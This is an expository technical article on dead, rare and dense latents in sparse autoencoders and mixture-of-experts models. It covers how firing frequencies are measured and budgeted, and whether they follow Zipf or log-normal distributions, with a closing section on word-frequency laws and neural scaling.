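# Dead units and long-tailed feature frequencies in sparse autoencoders and mixture-of-experts models

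## What are dead units, and how do they differ from rare ones?

A sparse neural network uses only a few of its units at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are sparse networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger model to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Mixture-of-experts models contain many parallel sub-networks, only a few of which run on any given piece of text. In both, training often leaves some units that never switch on, which researchers call dead units. Dealing with them is complicated because a working unit may also be silent almost all the time. The things that units stand for, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, differ enormously in how often they occur.

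### Sparse autoencoders and experts

Researchers train SAEs because individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model's activity at one layer is a vector, and a space of many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because concepts with overlapping directions interfere with one another.

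An SAE tries to recover those directions. Let x be the model's activation vector on one token (a word or a piece of one). The SAE has n units, called latents, and n is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of x. It computes

a = E(x − b) + c,  z = σ(a),  x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E has one row per latent and produces the pre-activations a. The sparsity step σ sets most of them to zero, and a latent "fires" on a token if its entry in z is still above zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b and c are learned biases. Training reduces the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction.

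SAE designs differ mainly in σ and in what they add to this loss. The original design uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of z. This penalty is a substitute for penalising the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which keeps a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero. It penalises the number of active latents directly and uses an approximate gradient to train through the jump at the threshold.

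TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest pre-activations for each token. A variant from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes k only as an average over a batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can have more active latents than simple ones. Many trainers also add an auxiliary term to the loss. In the general formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), this term is meant to make sure that all latents fire.

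A mixture-of-experts layer has the same structure with larger units, called experts, each of which is a whole sub-network. A small component called a router scores the experts for every token, and typically only the k highest-scoring ones run. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that this is TopK applied to experts instead of latents. Training usually includes some form of load balancing, which pushes the experts towards processing equal numbers of tokens.

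### A fixed budget of firings

The firing frequency of a latent (often called "density" in the literature) is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. On any dataset, the firing frequencies of all the latents add up to L0.

The proof that the firing frequencies sum to L0 uses a table with a row for each of N tokens and a column for each of n latents. An entry is 1 if the latent fires on the token and 0 otherwise, and T is the number of ones. Each row sums to the number of latents active on that token, so the average row sum, T/N, is L0. The column for latent i sums to N·pᵢ, where pᵢ is its firing frequency. The columns together contain all T ones, so N·Σpᵢ = T and Σpᵢ = T/N = L0. Ayonrinde counts in the same two ways when treating sparsity as a budget. B tokens with k latents each use kB firings, and F latents with m tokens each use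 the same number if mF = kB.

Gao and colleagues compare several designs at 32,768 latents, and k = 32 is a common choice. The mean firing frequency is then 32/32,768, or about 0.1%, however well or badly the SAE has learned. This mean includes dead latents, so if 70% are dead, the remaining 9,830 must average 0.33%.

When k is fixed, the latents' firing frequencies always add up to k, so if a training method makes the rare latents fire more, the common ones must fire less. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the sum can rise because L0 isn't fixed, but this increases the sparsity penalty. Expert frequencies also have a fixed sum when each token goes to a fixed number of experts. With 64 experts and two per token, the average expert processes 1/32 of the tokens.

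### How long is a silence?

Trainers infer that a latent is dead from observing that it does not fire over some stretch of tokens. If a latent has firing frequency p and fires independently on each token, the probability that it does not fire for N tokens is (1 − p)^N, which is very nearly exp(−pN) for small p. The table gives this probability for three windows.

| Firing frequency p | Silent for 8,192 tokens | Silent for 10 million tokens | Silent for 102 million tokens |
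| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.92 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 0.00005 | about 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | over 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 10⁻⁸ | over 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

A percentage of dead latents is hard to interpret without knowing the window, and researchers have used windows across most of this range. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same figure. Bricken and colleagues checked during training for latents that had not fired in 12,500 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 102 million tokens. The first column roughly corresponds to counting within a single batch. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) warn against this in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* because it often marks rare latents as dead, and they use 10,000 steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. In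 other work, the window is whatever data the researchers had. For example, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), on medical search, counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries.

The same formula also bounds the frequency p of a latent that never fires in N tokens. If pN were above 3, the chance of seeing no firings would be less than exp(−3), or about 5%, so p is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. For 10 million tokens, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁷. A latent that appears dead in that window could still have a frequency of 10⁻⁸, and it would then fire about 400 times over the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE.

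Both results assume that firings are independent, but in text they tend to cluster. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, but an Arabic document is Arabic more or less throughout. If firings come in bursts of c tokens on average, the probability of silence depends on the number of bursts, so it is closer to exp(−pN/c), and the bound rises to 3c/N. For a frequency of 10⁻⁶, bursts of 100 tokens and a window of 10 million tokens, the probability of silence rises from 0.00005 to 0.90. Shuffling the data removes much of this clustering. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and mixed them, so that neighbouring tokens in a batch came from different texts. During training, p also changes as the weights change.

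### Dead, rare and meaningless

Some definitions avoid the window by using a cutoff on frequency. Barez and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires or fires "extremely rarely", and suggest 0.01% of tokens as a possible threshold, to be adapted to the case. That threshold is too high for the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, which has about 34 million latents. Roughly 65% of them were dead, and fewer than 300 fire on an average token. By the L0 identity, the live latents have a mean frequency below 0.003%, so a live latent with that mean frequency would count as dead under the 0.01% cutoff.

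A dead unit has not fired within a stated number of tokens. A rare unit fires, but at a frequency far below the mean. This difference matters a lot for training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, note that a dead latent receives zero gradient on its encoder weights, so it stays dead unless something else changes around it. A rare latent still receives a gradient each time it fires.

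Low frequency by itself does not show whether a latent means anything. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to Arabic script. Of the tokens on which it fires, 81% are Arabic, and the share rises to 98% when it fires strongly. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens, and a latent that fired that often would fire slightly more than the average latent in the 32,768-latent example, which gives some idea of how rare most latents have to be. Bricken and colleagues also found a separate group of latents, which they named the ultralow-density cluster, with frequencies around 10⁻⁷. They could interpret almost none of these and regard them as effectively dead, although a count of dead latents can miss them.

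Some evidence suggests that rarity does not generally indicate poor quality. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) sorts live latents by firing frequency and checks which still have a counterpart after pruning removes some of the language model's weights. Except in a few cases where pruning destroyed nearly everything, the rarest fifth survived much better than the most frequent fifth. Survival does not show that a latent is useful, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare latents are mostly noise.

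### Long tails

A distribution is long-tailed if a few items are very common and a great many are rare. The common items are called the head and the rare ones the tail. The best-known example is the Zipf distribution, in which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/rˢ. With s = 1, the tenth most common item occurs a tenth as often as the first, and the thousandth occurs a thousandth as often.

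The L0 identity shows that this simple form cannot hold exactly for the SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32. For the frequencies to add up to 32 with s = 1, the first latent would have to fire on 290% of tokens. Ayonrinde uses a shifted version, with frequency proportional to 1/(r + β)ˢ, which flattens the top of the curve, and estimates s ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8 for SAEs on activations the size of GPT-2's. With those values the example works out as follows:

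| Rank of latent | Firing frequency |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% |
| 10,000 | 0.038% |
| 32,768 | 0.012% |

About 3,900 latents, 12% of the dictionary, fire more often than the mean rate of 0.1%. The 1,000 most frequent latents account for 59% of all firings. The less frequent half of the dictionary accounts for 8%, or 2.6 of the 32 firings on an average token.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, can look similar. If the median frequency is 10⁻⁵ and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about two thirds of latents lie between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and the mean is 14 times the median. According to *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007), log-normal data can look like a power law (the family that includes Zipf) over part of their range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) say in *Power-law distributions in empirical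 data* that one can rarely, if ever, be certain that data come from a power law.

The choice between a Zipf and a log-normal distribution matters here because they differ in the far tail. Under a Zipf distribution with s = 1, each tenfold drop in frequency adds about ten times as many items, for as long as the law holds. Under a log-normal distribution, each further drop adds fewer items once the frequency is below the median. If concepts follow a Zipf distribution, there are always many more of them just below the frequency at which a latent starts to look dead.

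### Why silence is awkward to fix

Dead latents waste capacity. Simon and colleagues calculate that a dictionary of 32,000 latents, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts. The surviving latents may each have to cover several concepts, which brings back the superposition that the SAE was supposed to undo.

However, pressure to fire can also affect rare latents. As an extreme case, suppose a method makes all 32,768 latents in the shifted Zipf example fire equally often. The less frequent half would then account for 16 firings per token instead of 2.6, with the difference taken from the other half. The rarest latent would fire on 0.1% of tokens instead of 0.012%. If its concept still occurs on only 0.012% of tokens, at least seven in eight of its firings are mistakes. The latent can avoid these mistakes only by representing something more common, which leaves the rare concept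 without a latent of its own.

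## How often do the latents of trained sparse autoencoders fire?

Researchers usually plot firing frequencies as a histogram or a rank plot. A histogram of log frequency shows how many latents fire at about each rate. A rank plot shows frequency against rank, from most to least frequent, on logarithmic axes, so a Zipf distribution appears as a straight line. In published plots of both kinds, frequencies span several powers of ten, but the plots differ at the rare end, which matters most for dead units.

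### Two humps

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and resampled dead latents up to four times per run. They expected concepts to differ widely in frequency, so they judged a run partly by how many latents it had recovered and how rarely the rarest of these fired.

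Many of their histograms had two peaks. In a run called A/16, one was near 10⁻⁷ and the other near 10⁻⁵, though the second may combine peaks at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The peak near 10⁻⁷ is the ultralow-density cluster. The researchers report anecdotally that almost all latents outside this cluster made sense to them, unlike those inside it. In small experiments the two peaks were often completely separate. In runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty they overlapped, and the researchers also needed each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions to tell them apart.

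In very wide dictionaries, most latents were in the ultralow-frequency cluster, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Neel Nanda replicated the original work on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. About 60% of his latents had firing frequencies below 10⁻⁴ and formed a clearly separate hump in the distribution, but none were completely dead. Nanda reports that 4% of latents were dead and 7% were ultralow-frequency in the original work's main dictionary, which had 4,096 latents. He resampled latents by giving them new random weights, which may explain part of the difference.

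A cutoff of 10⁻⁴ would not work for A/16 because it would include the interpretable hump at 10⁻⁵ in the cluster. The gap in the histogram identifies the cluster, and the gap's position varies from one SAE to another.

Nanda also found that the latents in the cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average direction. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, learned almost the same direction. But the decoder directions looked random. Removing the whole cluster, which made up 60% of the dictionary, lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

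### Latents that never found a use

Anthropic traced the shared direction to a few neurons in the language model that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The latents in the cluster have almost all of their encoder weight on these neurons. Other latents have similar weights on these neurons but also have large weights on others.

The proposed explanation is that a latent that has not learned a useful decoder direction adds reconstruction error and incurs the L1 penalty each time it fires. Training therefore lowers its pre-activation, and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero.

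The weakly active neurons behave differently because the SAE subtracts the bias b from its input. The encoder weight Eᵢⱼ multiplies xⱼ − bⱼ in the pre-activation aᵢ of latent i. If neuron j is weakly active on every token, this difference is close to a constant mⱼ, so the weight acts like a bias, adding roughly Eᵢⱼmⱼ to aᵢ each time. A gradient step that lowers aᵢ changes Eᵢⱼ in proportion to −mⱼ. All the failing latents drift in the same direction because the constants mⱼ come from the language model and its data, and so are the same for every latent and every random start.

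Anthropic confirmed some implications of this account on larger models. The account also fits an experiment in which Nanda forced the encoder weights to be perpendicular to the shared direction. A new cluster formed around a different direction, as expected if any direction with a nearly constant input can serve as a negative bias. Anthropic concluded that the cluster was simply a case of the L1 penalty killing latents before they learned a useful direction.

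On this account, the hump of rarely firing latents is not evidence about rare concepts. Their frequency of 10⁻⁷ may not mean much either, since it could just reflect how far they had declined when training stopped. Bricken and colleagues did find that more of them died with longer training. However, Nanda saw a cluster rise late in training, from below 10⁻⁵ after about 1.6 billion tokens to between 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻⁴ by 2 billion, which this explanation does not obviously account for.

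### A bell curve without a second hump

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that the logarithm of firing frequency had a single peak and was approximately Gaussian, so the frequencies themselves were approximately log-normal. With k fixed, the peak moved to lower frequencies as the dictionary size n grew. Some shift is unavoidable because the mean frequency is k/n.

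The missing hump is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, since TopK has no L1 penalty to kill latents. But Gao and colleagues also started each latent with matching encoder and decoder directions and used AuxK, an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a gradient. Either change could have removed the hump instead.

AuxK also affects the left edge of the histogram, because it begins to update a latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues note that this makes 10⁻⁷ "in some sense the minimum density", although a small coefficient on the auxiliary loss might let some latents fall lower. Based on the earlier table of silences, AuxK would often update a latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ but hardly ever one with a frequency of 10⁻⁶.

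The count also becomes unreliable at about the same frequency. Gao and colleagues measured frequencies on 15 million tokens, where a latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ fires 1.5 times on average. If firings are independent, 22% of such latents would not fire at all, and a logarithmic histogram cannot show a frequency of zero. Most of a cluster at 10⁻⁷ would still appear, but at 10⁻⁸ only 14% of the latents would have fired at least once. The histogram is therefore good evidence against a cluster like the one in A/16 but weak evidence against a cluster at lower frequencies.

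Random sampling also makes the measured frequencies of rare latents more spread out than their true frequencies. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire once per 15 million tokens on average. In a sample of 15 million tokens, about 368 of them would not fire, 368 would fire once, 184 twice and 80 three times or more. Taken at face value, these counts would make some latents look rarer than others, even though all have the same true frequency. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) models each count as a Poisson draw from an underlying rate. Under that model, heavy-tailed rates produce heavy-tailed counts, so the counts preserve the general shape of the distribution even though they are unreliable for individual rare latents.

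### A power law with a missing tail

Ayonrinde described the latent firing frequencies in SAEs released by Gao and colleagues as a Zipf distribution. He fitted the shifted curve introduced earlier, estimating its exponent and offset β from firing counts over 100 million tokens. R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, was 0.982 over the whole dictionary and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired less often than the curve predicts.

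Log-normal and Zipf distributions seem incompatible as descriptions of the same family of SAEs, since they look very different in a histogram of log frequency. In the earlier example of a shifted Zipf distribution with 32,768 latents and k = 32, the rarest latent has a frequency of 0.012%, and about 90% of the dictionary lies within a factor of ten above it. The histogram rises steadily towards the rare end and then ends abruptly, whereas a log-normal distribution gives a bell curve, which also falls off gradually on the rare side.

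The shortfall beyond rank 20,000 could account for that left side. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, 39% fall beyond that rank. Moving many of them to lower frequencies would turn the cliff into a slope, and the histogram would look more like a lopsided bell. The two descriptions may therefore differ mainly because Gao and colleagues include the rare latents in their curve, while Ayonrinde treats them as an exception that needs explaining.

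Ayonrinde's explanation is that these latents are underused. Latents that fire less get fewer gradient updates, so they become less useful and fire even less, until they die. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter of the dictionary and fires less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for its rank.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar shape in another model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They used 50 million tokens and an auxiliary loss for dead latents, and raised k with dictionary size to keep the mean frequency at 1/256, or 0.39%. Straight lines fitted to the rank plots had exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 and R² between 0.868 and 0.887. Each curve was fairly straight in the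 middle and dropped sharply in the tail.

Peter and Søgaard counted firings on only 100,000 tokens, but the drop is probably not a sampling effect. The mean latent fires about 390 times in such a sample. If the power law continued to the last rank, the L0 identity implies that even the rarest latent would fire roughly 10 to 40 times, depending on the exponent. Counting noise at that level is too small to produce a sharp drop. The short training run is a more plausible cause, since a concept with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would have appeared only about 50 times in 50 million tokens.

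Vision models give steeper curves. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) trained an SAE with k = 16 on a vision model and counted how many images activated each latent in seven datasets, including images of birds, cars, food and flowers. Straight-line fits gave exponents from 1.20 to 2.32, with R² between 0.917 and 0.973. Between 0.25% and 1.83% of the active latents fired in more than half of the images. These figures are not directly comparable with those for language models because they count images instead of tokens. *Visual Words Meet BM25* takes the fits as confirmation that its latents, like words, have a heavy-tailed distribution, and *Latent Terms* (2026) also describes the vocabularies that SAEs extract from text-retrieval models as Zipfian.

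### Why a high R² does not identify a power law

Frequencies sorted from high to low always form a falling curve, and a straight line can account for most of the variation in many such curves. The share it accounts for can be calculated exactly for a log-normal distribution.

When a large dictionary has log-normal frequencies, a straight line fitted to log frequency against log rank, with one point per latent, has an R² of 0.82 whatever the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the log frequencies. The log frequency at rank r is μ + σz, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability u = r/n, and n is the dictionary size. R² is therefore the squared correlation between ln u and z. Since u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that correlation is always −0.903, and −ln u has an exponential distribution with variance 1. The fitted exponent is then 0.903σ, so it measures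 only how spread out the frequencies are.

Leaving the ends of the curve out of the fit raises R². For ranks 100 to 20,000 in a dictionary of 32,768, a straight line fitted to log-normal frequencies on a log-log plot has an R² of 0.96, even though the curve is almost five times as steep at rank 20,000 as at rank 100. This curvature barely lowers R² because most of the latents have high ranks, which are close together on a logarithmic axis.

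*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* gives two more examples of the problem. A straight line reached an R² of 0.962 on simulated data that did not come from a power law. It reached 0.898 on counts of links between blogs, although a log-normal fit those counts far better than the best power law did, with a log-likelihood about 1,263 higher.

| Data | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Exact log-normal, all ranks | 0.82 |
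| Exact log-normal, ranks 100 to 20,000 of 32,768 | 0.96 |
| Blog links | 0.90 |
| Simulated data from another distribution | 0.96 |
| SAEs on Gemma 2 2B (Peter and Søgaard) | 0.87–0.89 |
| Vision SAE (*Visual Words Meet BM25*) | 0.92–0.97 |
| SAEs on GPT-2 small, all ranks (Ayonrinde) | 0.98 |
| SAEs on GPT-2 small, ranks 100 to 20,000 (Ayonrinde) | 0.996 |

The values for Gemma 2 2B are not much higher than an exact log-normal would give, and other distributions can produce values in the same range as those for the vision SAE. Ayonrinde's 0.996 is more impressive, and the middle of that curve may well be straighter than a log-normal's. The comparison slightly favors the Zipf curve, though, because its offset is an extra parameter that lets it bend near the top.

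Clauset and Shalizi instead recommend first estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, together with x_min, the smallest value above which the power law is supposed to hold. The second step is to measure the distance between the data and the fitted law, and to reject the law if fewer than a tenth of synthetic samples from it fit as badly as the data do. The last step is to compare the law's likelihood with that of alternatives such as the log-normal. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also recommends maximum likelihood with a similar goodness-of-fit test.

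Clauset and Shalizi tested line fitting on synthetic data with a true exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to the histogram gave about 1.5 or less, while a line fitted to the rank plot gave 2.57 for whole numbers and 2.49 for continuous ones. So the exponents that researchers read off rank plots could be about right if the data follow a power law, but the fitted line can't show whether they do.

This procedure needs a change before it can answer questions about dead latents, because it keeps only frequencies above x_min and so discards the rare latents. An SAE could pass the test however its rare latents were distributed. A better comparison would fit both distributions to the firing counts of all latents, including counts of zero. If f(p) is the proposed distribution of frequencies, the probability that a latent fires m times in N tokens is the average of the Poisson probability e^(−Np)(Np)^m/m!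 over f(p). A latent with no firings then contributes the average of e^(−Np) over f(p). Firings come in bursts, so counting the documents in which a latent fires would be safer than counting tokens. The published fits to SAEs were assessed with R² instead of this kind of comparison.

The choice of curve affects which latents count as dying. Suppose the true frequencies are log-normal, with a spread that gives a straight-line fit through ranks 100 to 20,000 an exponent of 1. Latents at the start of the rarest quarter would fire 47% as often as the line predicts, and those at rank 29,500 only 23% as often. Every latent in the rarest quarter would then meet Ayonrinde's definition of dying, even if nothing were wrong with it. These latents may still be underused, as Ayonrinde argues, but the shortfall alone isn't enough to show it.

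The straight part is similarly hard to explain. Ayonrinde suggests that latents might be Zipf-distributed for the same reasons as words, whose frequencies in English fit the same formula with an exponent of 1 and an offset of 2.7 instead of 6.8. Ayonrinde also suggests a rich-get-richer process, in which latents that happen to be strongly active early in training receive more updates and become more useful. In that case, training would produce part of the distribution, and the concepts would not need to be Zipf-distributed.

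Other researchers build on the power law. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make Zipf frequencies the default in their synthetic data and cite Ayonrinde among their reasons. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^(1+α). They ask whether a larger SAE finds rarer concepts or uses its extra latents to represent ever finer pieces of common ones. Adding latents to a concept that varies along several dimensions may reduce its reconstruction loss only gradually, as n^(−β) for n latents. In their model, the extra latents accumulate on common concepts if β is smaller than α.

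If the exponents for Gemma 2 2B also applied to concepts, α would be between 0 and 0.2, so latents would pile up only if β were very small. But this assumes roughly one latent per concept, which is false if latents pile up. Michaud and colleagues say they do not know the true distribution of concept frequencies.

### The latents that fire most

At the high end of the frequency distribution, some latents, called dense latents, fire on more than 10% of tokens. They seem surprising in a method designed to find sparse structure. There are few of them, but they account for a large share of all firings.

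Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same dense latents in their SAEs on GPT-2 small. The most frequent one fired on about 40% of tokens and was more active later in the text. Another fired on about 35% and was more active at earlier positions. A latent for the first token fired on about 30%, and one for repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, fired on about 20%. Together, these four account for 1.25 firings per token, or 4% of all firings when k = 32.

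Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suspected a failure of optimisation, in which the less frequent latent of a pair cancels out mistaken activations of the other. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, instead interpret a pair as representing a single direction along which the model's activity takes both positive and negative values. An SAE needs two latents for this because a latent's activation can't be negative. They scored each latent by how closely some other latent opposed it in both encoder and decoder direction. Most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, where 1 means an exact opposite.

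Their main experiment tested whether dense latents come from the language model or from SAE training. They took TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on 1 billion tokens from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace that the dense latents span. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs had far fewer dense latents when measured on 100 million tokens. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not cause this drop. The number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

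This shows that the dense latents reconstruct something specific in the model's activity, but that something could still be useless to the model. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for functions, using Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. They sorted dense latents into six classes:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
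- Context-binding latents follow whichever topic is currently active, so their meaning changes from text to text.
- Nullspace latents lie in directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next, and some of them control how confident the prediction is.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a particular letter.
- Meaningful-word latents fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
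- PCA latents reconstruct the direction in which the model's activity varies most.

The evidence is stronger for some of these classes than for others. For certain nullspace latents, removing the latent's direction changed the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions much more than removing a random latent's direction did. Freezing the model's normalisation step reduced this effect, which suggests that these latents affect entropy partly through normalisation.

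For context-binding latents, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activity towards one member of an opposite pair and asked another language model which topic the resulting text resembled. For the best pairs, the judge rated only 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw example topics from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. This supports the idea that the meaning depends on context, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a single abstract meaning that nobody has managed to describe. For PCA latents, there is little evidence beyond the match in direction.

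At layer 25, 21 alphabet latents are dense and make up 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each fires on over 10% of tokens, so together they account for more than 10 firings of the budget on an average token. Layer 25 is an extreme case, because dense latents become more common in the last two layers.

The number of dense latents in an SAE also depends partly on its training settings, even if the model has a dense subspace. Anthropic tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which stops growing once an activation is large and so does not shrink strong activations. Reconstruction improved at a given L0, but the SAEs had many more high-frequency latents, the most frequent of which fired on over 10% of tokens. The latents were also much harder to interpret overall. Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they raised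 k to 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations. At that point the SAE can do well by using a few hundred directions on most tokens.

Some latents may fire often simply because they represent general concepts. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on summary vectors of about 420,000 abstracts in astronomy and computer science. They found families of latents in which a frequent "parent" covers a broad topic and rarer "children" cover parts of it. No latents were dead at the end of training, where a dead latent is one that did not fire during a full pass through the data. But the dictionaries were small. With 3,072 latents and k = 16, the average latent fires on one abstract in 192, which leaves little room for very rare latents.

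Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. They suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse concepts, but they can't yet distinguish these from latents that track a single dense concept.

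## Should latent frequencies match the frequencies of real concepts?

A long tail of rarely firing latents is easier to accept if the frequencies of real concepts are also long-tailed. Nobody can list a language model's concepts and count them, so the evidence is indirect and comes from word frequencies, how language models improve with size, and a few hundred concepts that are easy to search for. Even if concept frequencies are long-tailed, the latent frequencies of a well-trained SAE can be quite different from them.

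### Words

Word frequencies roughly follow a Zipf distribution in every language linguists have examined. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, argues that the usual plots make the fit look better than it is. Researchers normally estimate a word's rank and its frequency from the same text, so even equally likely words would produce a falling curve. Piantadosi randomly split each word's occurrences in a corpus of American English, using one part to estimate rank and the other to estimate frequency. The law still accounted for most of the variation, but the deviations were clearly not random, even among the 25 most common words. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on over 30,000 texts, and one version passed a goodness-of-fit test on more than 40% of them.

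The reason words follow Zipf's law matters for SAEs. If the cause is how often people need each meaning, concepts should have a long tail too. But some linguists regard the law as a statistical artifact. Random typing also gives a near-Zipfian curve, because it produces short "words" often and long ones rarely. Piantadosi got a near-Zipfian curve from real English by splitting it at the letter "e" instead of at spaces.

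The artifact explanation has problems. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) uses three statistical tests to show that random and real texts have inconsistent rank distributions. Random typing also can't explain why a word's meaning predicts its frequency. Piantadosi cites a comparison of words for basic meanings such as "mother" in 17 languages, in which log frequencies correlated between languages with an average R² of 0.53. In English, Russian and Italian, the frequency of a number word falls roughly as the inverse square of the number. The names of months, planets and chemical elements also have near-Zipfian frequencies, although nature largely determines which things there are to name.

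Other findings weaken the link between word frequencies and meanings. Vulgar synonyms for the same thing have near-Zipfian frequencies. In an experiment, 25 people wrote stories about eight aliens with invented names, and the frequencies of the names were near-Zipfian even though the instructions treated all eight alike. Piantadosi concludes that no existing explanation accounts for all these facts. Lestrade (2017) later proposed in *Unzipping Zipf's law* that Zipf's law arises because word classes differ in size and words must be specific enough to be distinctive but general enough to reuse. In a computational model, neither factor alone was enough to produce the law.

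An SAE trains on activations from text, so its training data mentions the main alien more often than the minor ones, whatever the reason for the difference. It is harder to extend this argument from words to the concepts inside a language model, because many of those concepts do not correspond to single words.

### Skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) arrive at a similar distribution by a different argument in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Their quantization hypothesis is that what a model must learn consists of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that models learn the most useful quanta first. They also hypothesize that how often predictions use each quantum follows a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α).

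This would explain why a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. A model that has learned only the first n quanta still has the higher loss on tokens that need the others. The fraction of such tokens is proportional to the sum of 1/k^(1+α) over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, so the avoidable loss falls as 1/N^α.

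The hypothesis holds on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. For the Pythia family of language models, the measured exponent α was 0.083, so quanta frequencies should fall as 1/k^1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens that would change the model's weights in similar ways, assuming that such tokens use the same skill. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24.

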